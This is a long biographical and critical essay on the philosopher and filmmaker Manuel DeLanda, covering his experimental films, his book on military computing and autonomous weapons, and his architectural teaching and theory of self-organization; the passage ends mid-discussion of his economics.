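# Manuel DeLanda: his career from experimental film to the philosophy of machines and emergence

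## The experimental films of 1975 to 1983

Manuel DeLanda (born in Mexico City in 1952) is a Mexican-American philosopher, artist and filmmaker who worked in New York from 1975. Many publications print his surname as De Landa. He made underground films until the early 1980s, then earned his living with computer graphics and programming. In 1991 he published his first book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, on the military origins of computing. He then taught mostly in schools of architecture, including those at Columbia, Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and the Pratt Institute. His second book, *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History*, came out in 1997, and *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy*, a study of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in 2002. His later books include *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006), *Philosophy and Simulation* (2011) and *Materialist Phenomenology*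 (2021). The books range from geology to the history of languages. Their common subject is the production of stable structures out of flows of material, which *1000 Years of War*, an interview in the journal CTheory, calls morphogenesis.

Much of DeLanda's vocabulary comes from two French writers, Deleuze (1925–1995) and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari (1930–1992). Their *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) attacked psychoanalysis for tracing desire back to the family of father, mother and child. They described desire instead as a productive flow through the whole of society, which "machines" of every sort connect and interrupt. *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) extended this treatment to rocks, animals, languages and armies. DeLanda reads them literally. In *De Landa Destratified*, a 1992 interview in the magazine Mondo 2000, he called them engineers of the year 2035. He took their remark that metals are the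 consciousness of the planet as a fair account of catalysts, which speed up some chemical reactions and slow down others.

The other part of the vocabulary comes from the sciences, and four terms matter from the start. Emergence occurs when the interaction of parts gives a whole properties and powers that the parts lack. For example, a traffic jam creeps backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Self-organization is the formation of order through the interaction of a system's parts, without a plan or a central controller, as when people walking both ways along a crowded pavement sort themselves into lanes. An attractor is a state or cycle of states towards which a system tends and to which it returns after a small push, as a nudged marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A phase transition is a sudden change in a system's form of order when some quantity passes a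 critical value, as when water freezes.

DeLanda applies these terms far outside physics. He told Mondo 2000 that the passage from nomadic hunter-gatherers to civilizations was a series of phase transitions, from something like a gas through a liquid to a crystal. The critic Ed Halter (2011), in *Abstract Machines*, the fullest essay on the films, notes that DeLanda denies these uses are merely metaphors. Halter also admits the temptation to see DeLanda's own switch from film to philosophy as a phase transition, though the term is plainly a metaphor there.

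### A graphic artist at film school

According to the film magazine Screen Slate, DeLanda was in his early twenties and already an accomplished commercial graphic artist when he came to New York to attend the School of Visual Arts. The city was in financial collapse, and he took a good Super-8 home-movie camera into the streets to record the devastation. He used the footage for years, in *Shit* (1975) and *Song of a Bitch* (1976) and then, cut down, in *Harmful or Fatal If Swallowed* (1982), which he intended as his last work on celluloid.

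DeLanda's teachers included the avant-garde film historian P. Adams Sitney, the critic Amy Taubin and the feminist video maker Joan Braderman. He was interested in philosophy before he went to film school. Halter quotes him as saying that "tripping got me into philosophy" when he was a teenager in Mexico, because psychedelic drugs made him ask what kind of existence the things they revealed could have.

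Many of the films began as undergraduate coursework, and several methodically break a rule that film students learn. Sources differ by about a year on when he finished some of them; the dates here come from Tom Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography*.

### Taking the conventions apart

Filmmakers usually film a conversation in shot and reverse shot. The camera shows one speaker, then the other from the opposite direction, and the viewer understands that they are facing each other in the same room. For this to work, the camera has to stay on one side of an imaginary line between the speakers, so that each keeps looking the same way across the screen. Editors call this the 180-degree rule.

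*The Itch Scratch Itch Cycle* (1976) is an eight-minute film that presents a quarrel between a man and a woman in five variations on shot and reverse shot, each odder than the last. One, in Halter's description, uses extreme close-ups of mouths that end in sudden zooms outward. In another, wipes (transitions in which one picture pushes the next off the screen) flick between the pair so fast that the image seems to reverberate. As in a series of laboratory experiments, the quarrel stays fixed while the editing varies. Halter describes DeLanda's target as the imaginary geography that cinema builds out of such conventions. The film breaks up that geography while the quarrel continues.

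*Incontinence: A Diarrhetic Flow of Mismatches* (1978) also denies viewers a stable sense of who is speaking. DeLanda reworked dialogue from *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, Edward Albee's play about a married couple, George and Martha, who fight through a long drunken night. Several actors play each of them. The two characters change sex, jump between places that could not adjoin, and sometimes appear to merge into one person. Characters also drop into a room from nowhere, and an underground cartoonist known as Professor Mamboozoo climbs out of a suitcase and later sets off firecrackers taped to his chest. The dialogue remains constant, so viewers have to identify George from the lines alone.

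The sound adds to the strain, because each cut jolts the ear as well as the eye. Conventional editors often let a voice or a piece of music run across a cut to hide it. DeLanda told the *Underground Film Bulletin*, a photocopied fanzine, that in his films a cut in the picture always comes with a cut in the soundtrack, and that the films were about "intensities, rhythms, colors, sounds".

In *Raw Nerves: A Lacanian Thriller* (1980), a thirty-minute thesis film, DeLanda turned to narration. In film noir, the Hollywood crime style of the 1940s and 1950s, a private detective often narrates his own case, and the audience trusts the voice because it belongs to the man on screen. DeLanda's detective finds a coded message on a roll of toilet paper in a men's lavatory, and a hard-boiled male voice tells the story over lurid colours, chevrons, swirls and electronic gurgling. At the end the voice turns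 out to belong to the femme fatale, who warns the audience never to trust the first-person pronoun and shoots the detective dead.

The subtitle refers to the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who held that a child becomes a self by entering language and taking up the word "I". DeLanda meant the film as an attack on Lacan, though it is easily taken for an illustration of his ideas. Rosenbaum (1983), in a profile for the magazine Omni, quotes him calling it "my personal testament against psychoanalysis". DeLanda said he moved the child's first encounter with language from a warm middle-class home to a cold public lavatory to show that the encounter is never private, since the father is always somebody else's boss or servant as well. *Anti-Oedipus* makes much the same objection to Freud, arguing that the family is never sealed off from society.

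### Billboards and cockroaches

*Ismism* (1979) is a silent, eight-minute film without actors. According to *Manuel DeLanda*, J&L Books' account of its volume of stills from the film, DeLanda altered advertisements and painted slogans around Manhattan under the tag "Ism Ism" between 1976 and 1981, much of it on 23rd Street, where he competed with the young Keith Haring and Jean-Michel Basquiat. He cut mouths, teeth and eyes out of other posters and pasted them over the smiling faces in cigarette advertisements. He painted the slogans a word or phrase at a time, far apart, and the film joins them into sentences such as "Use illegal surfaces for your art".

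DeLanda began filming to keep a record, and also shot the reactions of passers-by. Enns (2020), in *Manuel DeLanda*, a review of the same volume, reports that the material became something more when DeLanda edited it for Sitney's course. Rosenbaum (1981), in *Declarations of Independents*, observed that the montage lets film viewers see the phrases as parts of one manifesto, which pedestrians who came across a stray phrase could not know.

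Enns goes further and finds in the collages an early form of DeLanda's later theory of assemblages, wholes whose properties come from the interaction of their parts, though the parts can be detached and join other wholes. The comparison fits, since a mouth cut from one poster does become something else on another, but it would fit almost any collage since Dada equally well. It also leaves out how the sentences in *Ismism* were made. They have a meaning that none of the scattered phrases had, which is emergence of a sort, but DeLanda composed them, painted them and spliced them in order, whereas his later philosophy is chiefly about order that arises without anyone composing it.

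*Judgement Day* (1983) was the last of these films. It shows cockroaches stuck in a trap, filmed so close that they look monstrous, as they are crushed with fork prongs, drowned in honey and toothpaste, and burned, all to electronically processed screams. DeLanda had planned it as the first part of an apocalyptic series named after Jerry Falwell, the American television preacher, but he never made the rest. He told Rosenbaum that it was a tribute to "the real master race", the species likely to survive a nuclear war, and that he was taking revenge on it in advance. It is formally the plainest of his major films, without the earlier ones' games with editing. The audience is meant to look at human beings from an insect's scale, and perhaps from a future in which insects have outlived them.

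### Film as a body, and the viewer's labour

In 1981 DeLanda wrote programme notes for a screening at Anthology Film Archives, the New York cinema and archive for experimental work. In them he argued against semioticians, who studied film as a system of signs comparable to a language. He found their structure dry, whereas cinema, he wrote, has "a very wet body". Flows cross this body, carrying chunks of code such as words, gestures, habits of behaviour and rituals. A semiotician can analyse each of these codes, but in DeLanda's view the movement that carries them has no code of its own, so an inventory of signs will miss it. In *The Itch Scratch Itch Cycle*, for example, any viewer can decode an angry word or a pointing finger, but the speed at which the film alternates between the two faces is not a sign for anything.

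The notes, which Halter reproduces at length, then compare film to a vampire that lives on the energy spectators spend following a plot, from noticing simple patterns to drawing complicated inferences. DeLanda developed this claim about the spectators' work in "Wittgenstein at the Movies", a paper he gave at a conference in Monterey in May 1981.

The paper starts from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that many words for the mind are dispositional. To call a man irritable is to say how he would behave if provoked, not to report a hidden event inside him, just as "brittle" describes what a glass would do if struck. In Tyler's summary, DeLanda argues that film spectators constantly make such attributions. They credit a character with likely behaviour and with possible worlds in which it would appear, and so take an active part in the plot. He then compares two theories of meaning.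 The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, the source of most film semiotics, held that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs in a system, while for the later Ludwig Wittgenstein a word's meaning lies in its use. DeLanda prefers Wittgenstein because use leaves room for the spectator's labour.

*Raw Nerves* applies the theory. Viewers hear a male voice, see a detective, and easily imagine a single man with a past and a temper, but the last scene undoes that impression.

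Some of DeLanda's later philosophy already appears in this work. The talk of flows and codes comes from Deleuze and Guattari, which casts doubt on the short biography in *Manuel DeLanda Screening & Lecture* (2022), from the New York gallery Artists Space, that places his introduction to Deleuze after his turn to programming. Ryle's dispositions also resemble a later idea. A glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it, and DeLanda would later give real but unexercised powers a central place in his account of matter. But the unconscious, which runs all through the slogans of *Ismism*, dropped out of his writing, and Halter could find nothing he had published since the early 1980s that dealt specifically with film.

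### Reception and disappearance

The films were widely shown for student work. *Whitney Biennial 1979* (1979) lists DeLanda among the Whitney Museum exhibition's artists. The biography in *The New Materiality*, a lecture series at the Angewandte in Vienna, dates this a year too early. He had solo programmes at Anthology in 1978, the Collective for Living Cinema in 1980 and Millennium in 1981. J. Hoberman praised him in *The Village Voice* and chose an early version of *Harmful or Fatal If Swallowed* as one of the ten best films of 1981. Scott MacDonald interviewed him for the first volume of *A Critical Cinema* (1988).

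Jonathan Rosenbaum wrote the most about DeLanda, and gave him a chapter in *Film: The Front Line – 1983*, a survey that passed over established figures such as Maya Deren and Stan Brakhage for lesser-known filmmakers. He admired DeLanda but found "a touch of the happy charlatan" in him. In a passage reprinted in Moving Image Source's *The Films of Manuel DeLanda* (2011), he observed that DeLanda's stances defied the system while embodying and benefiting from it. DeLanda partly conceded this about his billboards. When MacDonald suggested that their deformed faces were a comment on smoking, DeLanda replied that he had probably helped to sell cigarettes.

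In 1985 Nick Zedd, the filmmaker who published the *Underground Film Bulletin*, issued a manifesto for the Cinema of Transgression. The text, in UbuWeb's *The Cinema of Transgression (1979-1993)*, lists DeLanda among the "underground invisibles". He was an odd ally for Zedd, who wanted to blow up all film schools, throw off film theory and bury structuralism, because he had made his films at a film school, drawing on film theory, and partly for Sitney, the critic who named structural film. The word "transgression" was also linked to DeLanda's classroom, since the reviewer Johannes Schönherr traces Zedd's use of it to a notice by Amy Taubin.

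DeLanda and the movement did share an interest in shocking audiences. In 1981, at The Kitchen, a Manhattan performance space, he and Mamboozoo fired a shotgun loaded with blanks and released snakes, frogs and mice, and most of the audience fled. In *Films That Spill* (Rutgers University Press), a study of the movement, Marie Sophie Beckmann argues that such filmmaking habitually extended into performance, music and art. This description fits DeLanda, whose best-known short film began as graffiti. Schönherr warns, however, that the book has little close discussion of individual films.

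DeLanda stopped making his own films in 1983 but continued for a while in video with Braderman. She criticizes the supermarket tabloid the *National Enquirer* in *Natalie Didn't Drown* (1983) and the popular television soap opera *Dynasty* in *Joan Does Dynasty* (1986). She delivers the criticism herself, in a style she called stand-up theory, while electronic effects place her inside the images she is discussing. Artists Space credits DeLanda as co-director of both videos and attributes the "visual delirium" of the first to him. By the time the second appeared, he had published "Policing the Spectrum", an essay on surveillance and computing.

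The films went out of view by the end of the decade. DeLanda withdrew them after the original negatives went missing, according to an archival note to Hallwalls' *Manuel Delanda* (1980), the record of a screening at an arts centre in Buffalo. SF Cinematheque's *Unplug Your Orgasm From the Machine* (1994), a programme named after one of his slogans, billed them as rarely seen, and they remained so until Anthology Film Archives restored them.

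## Computing and War in the Age of Intelligent Machines, 1980 to 2003

### From film to graphics software

DeLanda took up computing at about the time he was finishing his last films. Accounts date the change to 1980 or 1982. The Angewandte biography gives 1982 and describes him from then on as a programmer and an independent researcher in cognitive and computer science. In January 1986 the journal Afterimage published an interview in which he told Scott MacDonald about his software for three-dimensional cityscapes. Tyler's list of the interview's topics also includes "phone freaks", hobbyists who broke into the telephone network to explore it. Programs like DeLanda's store a building as the coordinates of its corners. They calculate where each corner falls on a flat screen from any viewpoint the user chooses, so they can show a street from angles that nobody has drawn.

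By 1992 DeLanda was making his living by modelling on expensive 3D graphics programs, according to Mondo 2000's introduction to an interview with him. The critic Erik Davis, who conducted the interview and had reviewed DeLanda's first book earlier that year, said the work was for advertising. Davis reprinted the review with a new introduction as *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Burning Shore, 2024). DeLanda, who had once pasted teeth over the faces in cigarette posters, now supported his reading by making commercial images. Davis admired him as an outsider and an autodidact, and thought there should be more like him.

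### "Policing the Spectrum"

The first substantial result of this reading was "Policing the Spectrum", a 1986 essay in a volume on the city from the journal Zone. It is about how states police abstraction, the process of turning messages, landscapes or bodily skills into forms that people can copy, send or calculate with. In Tyler's summary, DeLanda argued that abstraction takes many forms and always needs concrete equipment, objecting to the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who had written as if it were only a matter of signs replacing reality. His cases included the covert mapping of Tibet, the German cipher machine Enigma, the CIA, the early hackers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. He argued that spies have to improvise a new method for every new abstract space, and that critics looking for gaps in their control need to be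 just as unsystematic.

While writing the essay, DeLanda told the *Underground Film Bulletin* that part of it treated spies as "machines of interpretation". Halter reports that another part was about cellular automata, which DeLanda described as "little abstract robots defined by some rules". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to a simple rule based only on its neighbours.

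The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and all other cells are dead. Four live cells in a two-by-two square stay as they are, because each has three live neighbours and no cell outside the square touches more than two of them. If one of the four is removed, the remaining three have two live neighbours each and survive, while the empty corner has three and becomes live again at the next tick. The square therefore behaves as an attractor, at least for a disturbance of that size.

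A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks, and it keeps travelling as long as the rest of the grid is empty. Yet no cell ever moves, and Conway's rules contain nothing about movement. The glider is about as pure an example of emergence as anyone can draw on squared paper, which explains why DeLanda returned to cellular automata for the rest of his career.

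DeLanda also exaggerated how much arises spontaneously in Conway's Game of Life. In *Mondo 2000* he spoke of "glider-generating guns spontaneously forming" on the grid. Gliders do turn up unplanned, but a group around the programmer Bill Gosper at MIT designed the first gun, a pattern that keeps emitting them, to win a prize that Conway had offered. In the same interview DeLanda discussed Chris Langton's finding at Los Alamos that automata produce their richest patterns when their rules are neither too rigid nor too loose, a region known as the edge of chaos, and suggested that liquids might be natural computers. By 2003 he was less enthusiastic. In *1000 Years of War* he complained that each famous scientist in the field wanted a favourite phenomenon to explain everything, citing the edge of chaos and Stephen Wolfram's special automaton rule as examples.

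A version of the essay, with the same title, became the third and final chapter of *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991).

### The robot historian

DeLanda opens the book by imagining a robot of the future that writes the history of its own kind. A human historian would give much of the space to inventors and generals, but the robot would see people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers", in a phrase that Davis quotes, because machines did not yet have reproductive organs. It would treat Napoleon as at most a catalyst and count the rifle among its ancestors. DeLanda also told Mondo 2000, in his own voice, that human beings might be such insects.

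DeLanda calls the robot's lineage the machinic phylum. He took the term from Deleuze and Guattari and defined it as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe", including those that technology draws on. One of his examples is the chemical clock, a reaction in which huge numbers of molecules change together at regular intervals, so the liquid can flash back and forth between colours. He told Mondo 2000 that the chemist who first saw this kind of order in the 1950s could not publish his results because it seemed so unlikely. Artisans draw on the phylum when they push a material to a threshold and use what happens there. A smith can heat and quench steel without a theory of crystals because he has learned from practice to recognise the colour at which the metal changes.

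Another of his examples, a bullet that becomes stable once it spins fast enough, fits the definition poorly. The bullet flies point first for much the same reason that a spinning top stays upright, and since it is a single rigid body, no order forms in it through the interaction of parts. DeLanda used "machinic phylum" in two ways, for the onset of self-organization and for the moment when separate pieces of technology begin to work as one system. The bullet fits the second use better, since it works as a system with its powder, its primer and the grooved barrel that makes it spin.

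### Clockwork, motor and network armies

In the first chapter, "Collision Course", DeLanda extends the idea to armies. Commanders, like artisans, look for the points at which weapons, tactics, strategy and supply work together as a single system. He sorts the resulting armies by the type of machine they resemble.

The army of Frederick the Great operated like a clockwork mechanism. Its soldiers were largely mercenaries and socially uprooted men. Officers could not trust them out of sight or inspire loyalty in them, so they moved the men in solid blocks and could barely change the plan once a battle had begun. Drill held the blocks together. In a later essay, DeLanda described how the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau had broken the loading and firing of a gun into tiny movements, redesigned them and made his men repeat them. The soldiers became far more efficient as a body, but each lost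 control of his own actions. DeLanda compared the cohesion that drill produces to entrainment, the process by which pendulum clocks on the same wall come to swing in time with each other.

Napoleon's army was a motor in the sense that it ran on a difference, as a steam engine runs on the difference between a hot reservoir and a cold one. The revolutionary state had a reservoir of loyal citizens, and it produced the difference by setting them against foreigners. Napoleon could trust these men to spread out, change formation and pursue a beaten enemy, and battles of annihilation replaced the cautious manoeuvres of the previous century. He also needed written orders, scouts and an organization to pass all the information to him.

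The conoidal bullet, a pointed projectile of the nineteenth century, made ordinary infantry accurate at long range. Dense formations became easy targets, so commanders gradually had to disperse their men. DeLanda said in 2003 that the bullet even upset the ranking of the services, because riflemen could now defeat artillery and force the gunners to hide. The robot's perspective works well here, since a small change in one component reorganized everything around it without anyone planning it.

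DeLanda's example of a network is the German Blitzkrieg of the Second World War. Radio linked tanks, aircraft, mobile artillery and infantry, and German officers let lower ranks take the initiative. He explains its strength with an argument about uncertainty that also supports most of his advice. War is full of bad weather, panic, bad luck and enemy action, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. A general who tries to control friction from the centre needs reports and explicit orders on everything, so messages multiply and total uncertainty rises. If he states the aim and lets his units choose the means, each level handles part of the uncertainty.

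John Mix, one of the interviewers in *1000 Years of War*, objected that the Blitzkrieg faltered when vehicles broke down, because German crews had to wait for mechanics, while many American soldiers could repair their own. DeLanda took this as support for his view. He replied that an army is brittle when its planners monopolize technical knowledge, and that flexibility requires both know-how and authority in the field.

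### Military money and the shape of computers

Radio networks need electronics, and DeLanda discusses the military's role in funding them in the second chapter, "Bloodless Transfusion". He writes that in 1953 the US Army Signal Corps was funding half of transistor technology, which was then too expensive for civilian buyers to sustain. *Economics, Computers and the War Machine*, his talk for the 1998 Ars Electronica festival in Linz, distinguished the military's influence in wartime from its influence in peacetime. Alan Turing conceived the computer in the 1930s to settle a question in mathematical logic, and wartime codebreaking taught him what stood in the way of building one. DeLanda agreed that the computer would still have arrived without the war, only later.

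DeLanda thought peacetime mattered more than wartime, because that was when the armed forces changed what computers were used for. His main example is numerical control, which the US Air Force promoted in the 1950s for making complicated machine parts in small batches, a job that had previously needed a skilled machinist. The Air Force paid for the research, the software, the operators' training and even the machines its contractors bought. Numerical control turned engineers' drawings into data that ran the drills and lathes. Along with the equipment, factories acquired a chain of command in which managers could direct the machines without going through the workers.

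In the talk, DeLanda also claimed that Silicon Valley's growth owed very little to government and military money. This is hard to believe and hard to reconcile with the book, since the region depended on transistors and chips whose early development, by his own account, the military had nurtured.

DeLanda's favourite example of the military undermining itself is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the Pentagon started in 1969. He argues that because an enemy could cripple a centralised network by destroying its centre, each ARPANET message carried enough information to be routed without a central controller. He probably makes too much of enemy attack, since the network's builders chiefly wanted to share scarce computers. But he was right that the Pentagon, a hierarchical institution, had funded a system that worked without a hierarchy.

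### Taking people out of the loop

DeLanda feared that commanders would hand decisions over to computers. Computers let a general staff collect more data than its officers can read, so the officers turn to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These programs only advise at first, but he expected military planners to be tempted to go further and give them executive power, because software does not tire, feel fear or disobey orders.

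DeLanda examined war games at the RAND Corporation, the think tank that advised the US Air Force. People who played political crisis games there looked for ways to cooperate and refused to start a nuclear war. Games played by computers lacked this human restraint. And if a game defines one side's gain as the other's loss, cooperation can never benefit both sides, whatever the real adversary wants. DeLanda worried that planners would forget these assumptions and treat the output as a forecast.

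DeLanda's Panspectron is a system of surveillance in which computers take over the watching. It is his successor to the Panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could see into every cell, and which Michel Foucault made the emblem of modern discipline. Bentham's guard had to choose whom to watch, but the Panspectron gathers signals of every kind from everyone and computers sort them afterwards. In a short catalogue essay of 2001, DeLanda argued that satellites, infrared sensors and night vision were spreading from military use to the observation of civilians in peacetime. In 2003 he saw no dramatic development beyond greater computing power. The NSA had already begun to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk in 2001, but the public did not learn how much it gathered until Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013.

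The development DeLanda traced ends with the predatory machine, a weapon that selects and attacks human targets by its own decision. *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Warner, 1993), a hostile review of the book in Technology Review, gives the engineer's objections to such a machine and also sets out DeLanda's evidence. A laser-guided bomb or a cruise missile is merely smart, because a person has chosen its target. DeLanda pointed to two prototypes that went further. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that flew into enemy airspace, provoked a radar station into switching on and then homed in on the signal. PROWLER was an unmanned armed vehicle that could attack on its own and treat people as prey. DeLanda put "deciding" in quotation marks when he wrote about the drone, and he conceded that true predators needed "radical new breakthroughs" and might be "far in the future".

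Warner thought that perception was the obstacle. It is easier for a drone to detect a radar pulse than for a vehicle to pick out a soldier in a video image. He still expected both weapons to reach the field in some form, because managers settle for what engineers find to be possible. PROWLER, for example, could patrol a fence even if it never worked well on a battlefield.

### The remedies

As an alternative, DeLanda wanted armies to push decisions down to soldiers in the field who have up-to-date information. He also wanted designers to build interfaces that keep a person at the centre of the system, so that people and computers think together and neither replaces the other. Dreamflesh's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* observes that he leaves clear criticism of the war machine to the book's final pages. According to Elon University's summary of his prediction, he had some hope that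 hackers and visionary scientists might open "escape routes" from military control of computer networks. He had no hope of dismantling the war machine by force.

DeLanda's case against central command fits less neatly with his objection to autonomous weapons than he supposed. He argues that local decisions cope better with friction, but an autonomous weapon also decides locally. A swarm of drones acting on its own sensors would disperse uncertainty just as a platoon does, and faster. His objection therefore needs another basis, which he gave almost in passing in 2003. He said the danger begins when people who do not go to war make the decisions, and that the soldiers who do the killing and dying "are never as careless as that". This argument rests on fear and conscience, which a drone lacks. "Never" is too strong, since soldiers on the spot have committed many massacres. But the weaker claim,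 that someone who may die has a reason to hesitate, is plausible, and remote-control pilots lack that reason just as robots do.

### Critics, and an audience of officers

Davis praised the book's synthesis but found the writing "about as elegant as an instruction manual", with leaps and digressions that sometimes resembled the chaos DeLanda liked to invoke. Warner was ruder about the same fault and also accused DeLanda of a reflexive dislike of the military. He wrote that DeLanda saw the alternative to high-tech war as no war, when the real alternative was war with cruder weapons and more dead soldiers. Warner's point about casualties is fair, and DeLanda gives it little weight. But much of the book is about how armies can fight better, so the charge of reflexive dislike is unfair.

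In 1998 DeLanda spoke at the School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where the US Army trains planners. Tyler records the title as "Singularities, Mathematical Models and Military Theory". DeLanda later said he had given only one live lecture to the military, in which he strongly criticized the drive to remove humans from the loop and urged that soldiers in the field have more power to make decisions than their superiors at the Pentagon.

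In *1000 Years of War*, Srikanth Mallavarapu asked whether the idea of self-organizing systems might serve to justify and celebrate militarization and free markets. DeLanda answered that the idea counts against central planners in both fields. This addresses who should command, but Mallavarapu was also asking what happens when a writer describes war as a natural process. Warner, for example, had already used DeLanda's quotation from the zoologist Richard Dawkins about arms races between species to conclude that invented weapons are as natural as claws and that intelligent ones may be inevitable. DeLanda plainly did not want that conclusion, but a history in which machines evolve and people pollinate them gives readers few grounds for rejecting it.

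Mallavarapu quoted DeLanda's admission, in the book's introduction, that his use of self-organization was "more analogical than mathematical". DeLanda agreed that he had not modelled warfare, either directly or from data over time. He said that nobody has the right to speak of an attractor without some mathematical evidence that one exists. The evidence may come from a long series of figures, such as prices or votes, and the researcher must then disturb the system and see whether it returns to its earlier state. The military chapters contain no established attractors by this test. The history of the bullet and the argument about friction are unaffected, because neither depends on the mathematics, but the claim that the same process shapes armies and chemical clocks remains a suggestion.

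### The threshold in 2003 and since

In the same interview, John Protevi asked whether a recent American drone strike that had killed six suspected members of al-Qaida in Yemen was a decisive step towards killer machines. DeLanda replied that an operator had guided the drone from a distance, so he did not think the "threshold" he had "warned against" had been crossed yet. He did notice that the Pentagon was moving from very expensive smart bombs to cheap satellite-guidance equipment that could be added to old bombs. He also predicted that the stigma of killing by drone would fade quickly, as the stigma of sniping had.

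When Davis reprinted his review in 2024, he found its subject more pressing than in 1992, though he admitted that outsiders could not know how far armies were using autonomous weapons in Gaza or Ukraine. Bareis and Bächle note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that it often remains unclear which technologies the term covers and what they can do. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the military theorist Zweibelson (2023) describes operators moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where the AI takes more of the responsibility, and then falling off the loop because they cannot keep up. DeLanda's definition of a predatory machine already covers a weapon that picks out people and attacks them unless its operator intervenes. It does not cover a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve, which is closer to the expert system of his first chapter. But if the proposals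 arrive faster than the officer can check them, approval becomes a formality and the program effectively has executive power.

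## Teaching architects and building a philosophy of matter and society, 1992 to 2010

DeLanda taught architecture students for more than twenty years. From 1995 to 2006 he was an adjunct associate professor, a part-time post outside the permanent faculty, at Columbia University's Graduate School of Architecture, Planning and Preservation. Cooper Union, also in New York, listed him as a visiting professor in the early 2000s and assigned him courses called Modern Architectural Concepts and Advanced Concepts. He was also an adjunct professor at the Pratt Institute and a lecturer at Princeton's School of Architecture. PennDesign's *Material Affectivity*, a notice of one of his lectures, lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Pennsylvania as well. In the spring of 2012 he taught a two-week course on self-organization and cities as a visiting professor at the University of Southern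 California.

He did most of this with a bachelor's degree in fine art. The European Graduate School in Switzerland, where he has held the Gilles Deleuze Chair, awarded him a doctorate in 2010, after he had published four books of philosophy. In 2000–01 he was a fellow at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his project was "The New Philosophy of Economics and the Internet". The European Graduate School's biography of him wrongly describes the fellowship as a post at Princeton University, which is a separate institution.

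DeLanda liked to call himself a street philosopher. Archinect's *Return of the Street Philosopher* (2005) describes a crash course he gave at Rice University that October, a version of his Columbia course on cities. After an introduction, he covered the economic, biological and linguistic sides of cities on successive days, following the order of his 1997 book.

### Breeding buildings

*A Primitive Parametric* recounts how, as computers spread through architecture studios in the late 1990s, designers began to describe their scripts as "genetic" algorithms for "breeding" forms. DeLanda could program, had written software for drawing cities, and had a theory of how matter takes shape. He combined these in *Deleuze and the Use of the Genetic Algorithm in Architecture*, a 2000 essay that he delivered in Madrid and London the following year. Columbia had hired him before he wrote it, but the essay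 shows what he could offer architects.

A genetic algorithm searches for designs by imitating evolution. To evolve a column, for example, the designer first describes it as a series of operations, such as drawing a line for the profile, rotating the line to make a solid, and cutting pieces away for the detail. These operations serve as the column's genes, and the designer marks where they may mutate, such as in the proportions of the line. The program then produces a generation of variants, the designer picks the ones that look promising, and the program combines their genes to make the next generation.

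DeLanda argued that this yields little without three ideas that Deleuze had brought together. The first, population thinking, treats a form as the product of a whole breeding community rather than a single original pair, so the designer has to put many varied buildings into the program and let mutations spread among them. The second, intensive thinking, concerns quantities that do not divide along with the thing they belong to. If a tank of water at 90 degrees is divided in half, each half has half the volume but is still at 90 degrees. Differences in such quantities drive processes, as when heat flows from a hot place to a cold one. For a building, the important distribution is that of stress. If the program represents only a column's shape, within three or four generations the column may end up where it supports nothing.

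Topological thinking deals with properties that survive stretching and folding, such as how parts connect. DeLanda had noticed that evolutionary art programs soon stop producing new forms and generate near-copies of their first good results. Animal evolution has kept producing new forms, and he suggested that body plans are part of the reason. The vertebrate plan fixes how parts connect but not their lengths or the number of toes, so one type of limb can become a horse's leg, a bird's wing or a human hand. An architect would need an equally flexible "abstract building", and personal style would lie in designing it, since choosing among the designs a program breeds from it is closer to breeding racehorses.

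DeLanda never supplied an abstract building in the essay, and he admitted that it was too early to say how anyone would design one. This is a serious gap, because an engineer can use large populations and stress calculations without drawing on Deleuze. Daniel Davis, a designer who counts the lecture among his favourites, found its philosophy a little dubious and wished DeLanda would explain the algorithm directly. Abel objects in *Virtual Evolution* that design programs of this type, including DeLanda's, have a selection problem. He heard the architect Greg Lynn present countless variants of a curved house without explaining what the curves were for, and called the result "toothbrush architecture". DeLanda's scheme would at least eliminate buildings that fall down, but the designer's taste alone would decide among the rest, with no test of whether people could live in them.

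### Pebbles, ports and antimarkets

*A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997) describes order that arose without a designer in the last millennium of Western history. Its three chapters cover the economies of cities, then the germs, plants and animals that live in and around them, and then languages. In each, a flow of material hardens into a structure, which then constrains the flow.

DeLanda modeled this hardening on sedimentary rock. A river carries small pebbles further than large ones, so it drops them in layers sorted by size, and minerals dissolved in the water later cement each layer into stone. He found the same two operations, sorting and consolidation, in the formation of species. Natural selection sorts genes, and reproductive isolation stops the sorted genes from mixing back into the rest. Social classes form in a similar way when a society sorts people into ranks and then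 fixes the ranks in law or custom. In a 1999 interview with Switch, an online journal at San José State University, DeLanda denied that he was explaining society by biology, because in his view the operations belong to no one field. The comparison with classes is apt but incomplete, because it leaves out that people know their own rank and that those at the top have their own reasons to fix the ranks in place.

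Layered rock is also his model of a hierarchy, a ranked structure with central command. He contrasts it with the meshwork, a decentralized network of unlike parts. Landlocked capitals such as Madrid and Vienna headed a ranking of smaller towns, whereas ports such as Venice, Genoa and Antwerp traded with one another in a network. Written Latin was a hierarchical language, while the Romance dialects changed gradually from village to village. DeLanda always added that real cases mix the two. His details are not always reliable. When Switch's interviewer challenged a remark about French towns, he said the remark was casual and accepted the correction.

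In economics, the contrast is between markets and antimarkets, a distinction DeLanda took from the French historian Fernand Braudel. Buyers and sellers in a market are too small to set prices, while an antimarket consists of large firms that set prices, plan strategically and run themselves by command. Braudel used the word "capitalism" only for antimarkets.

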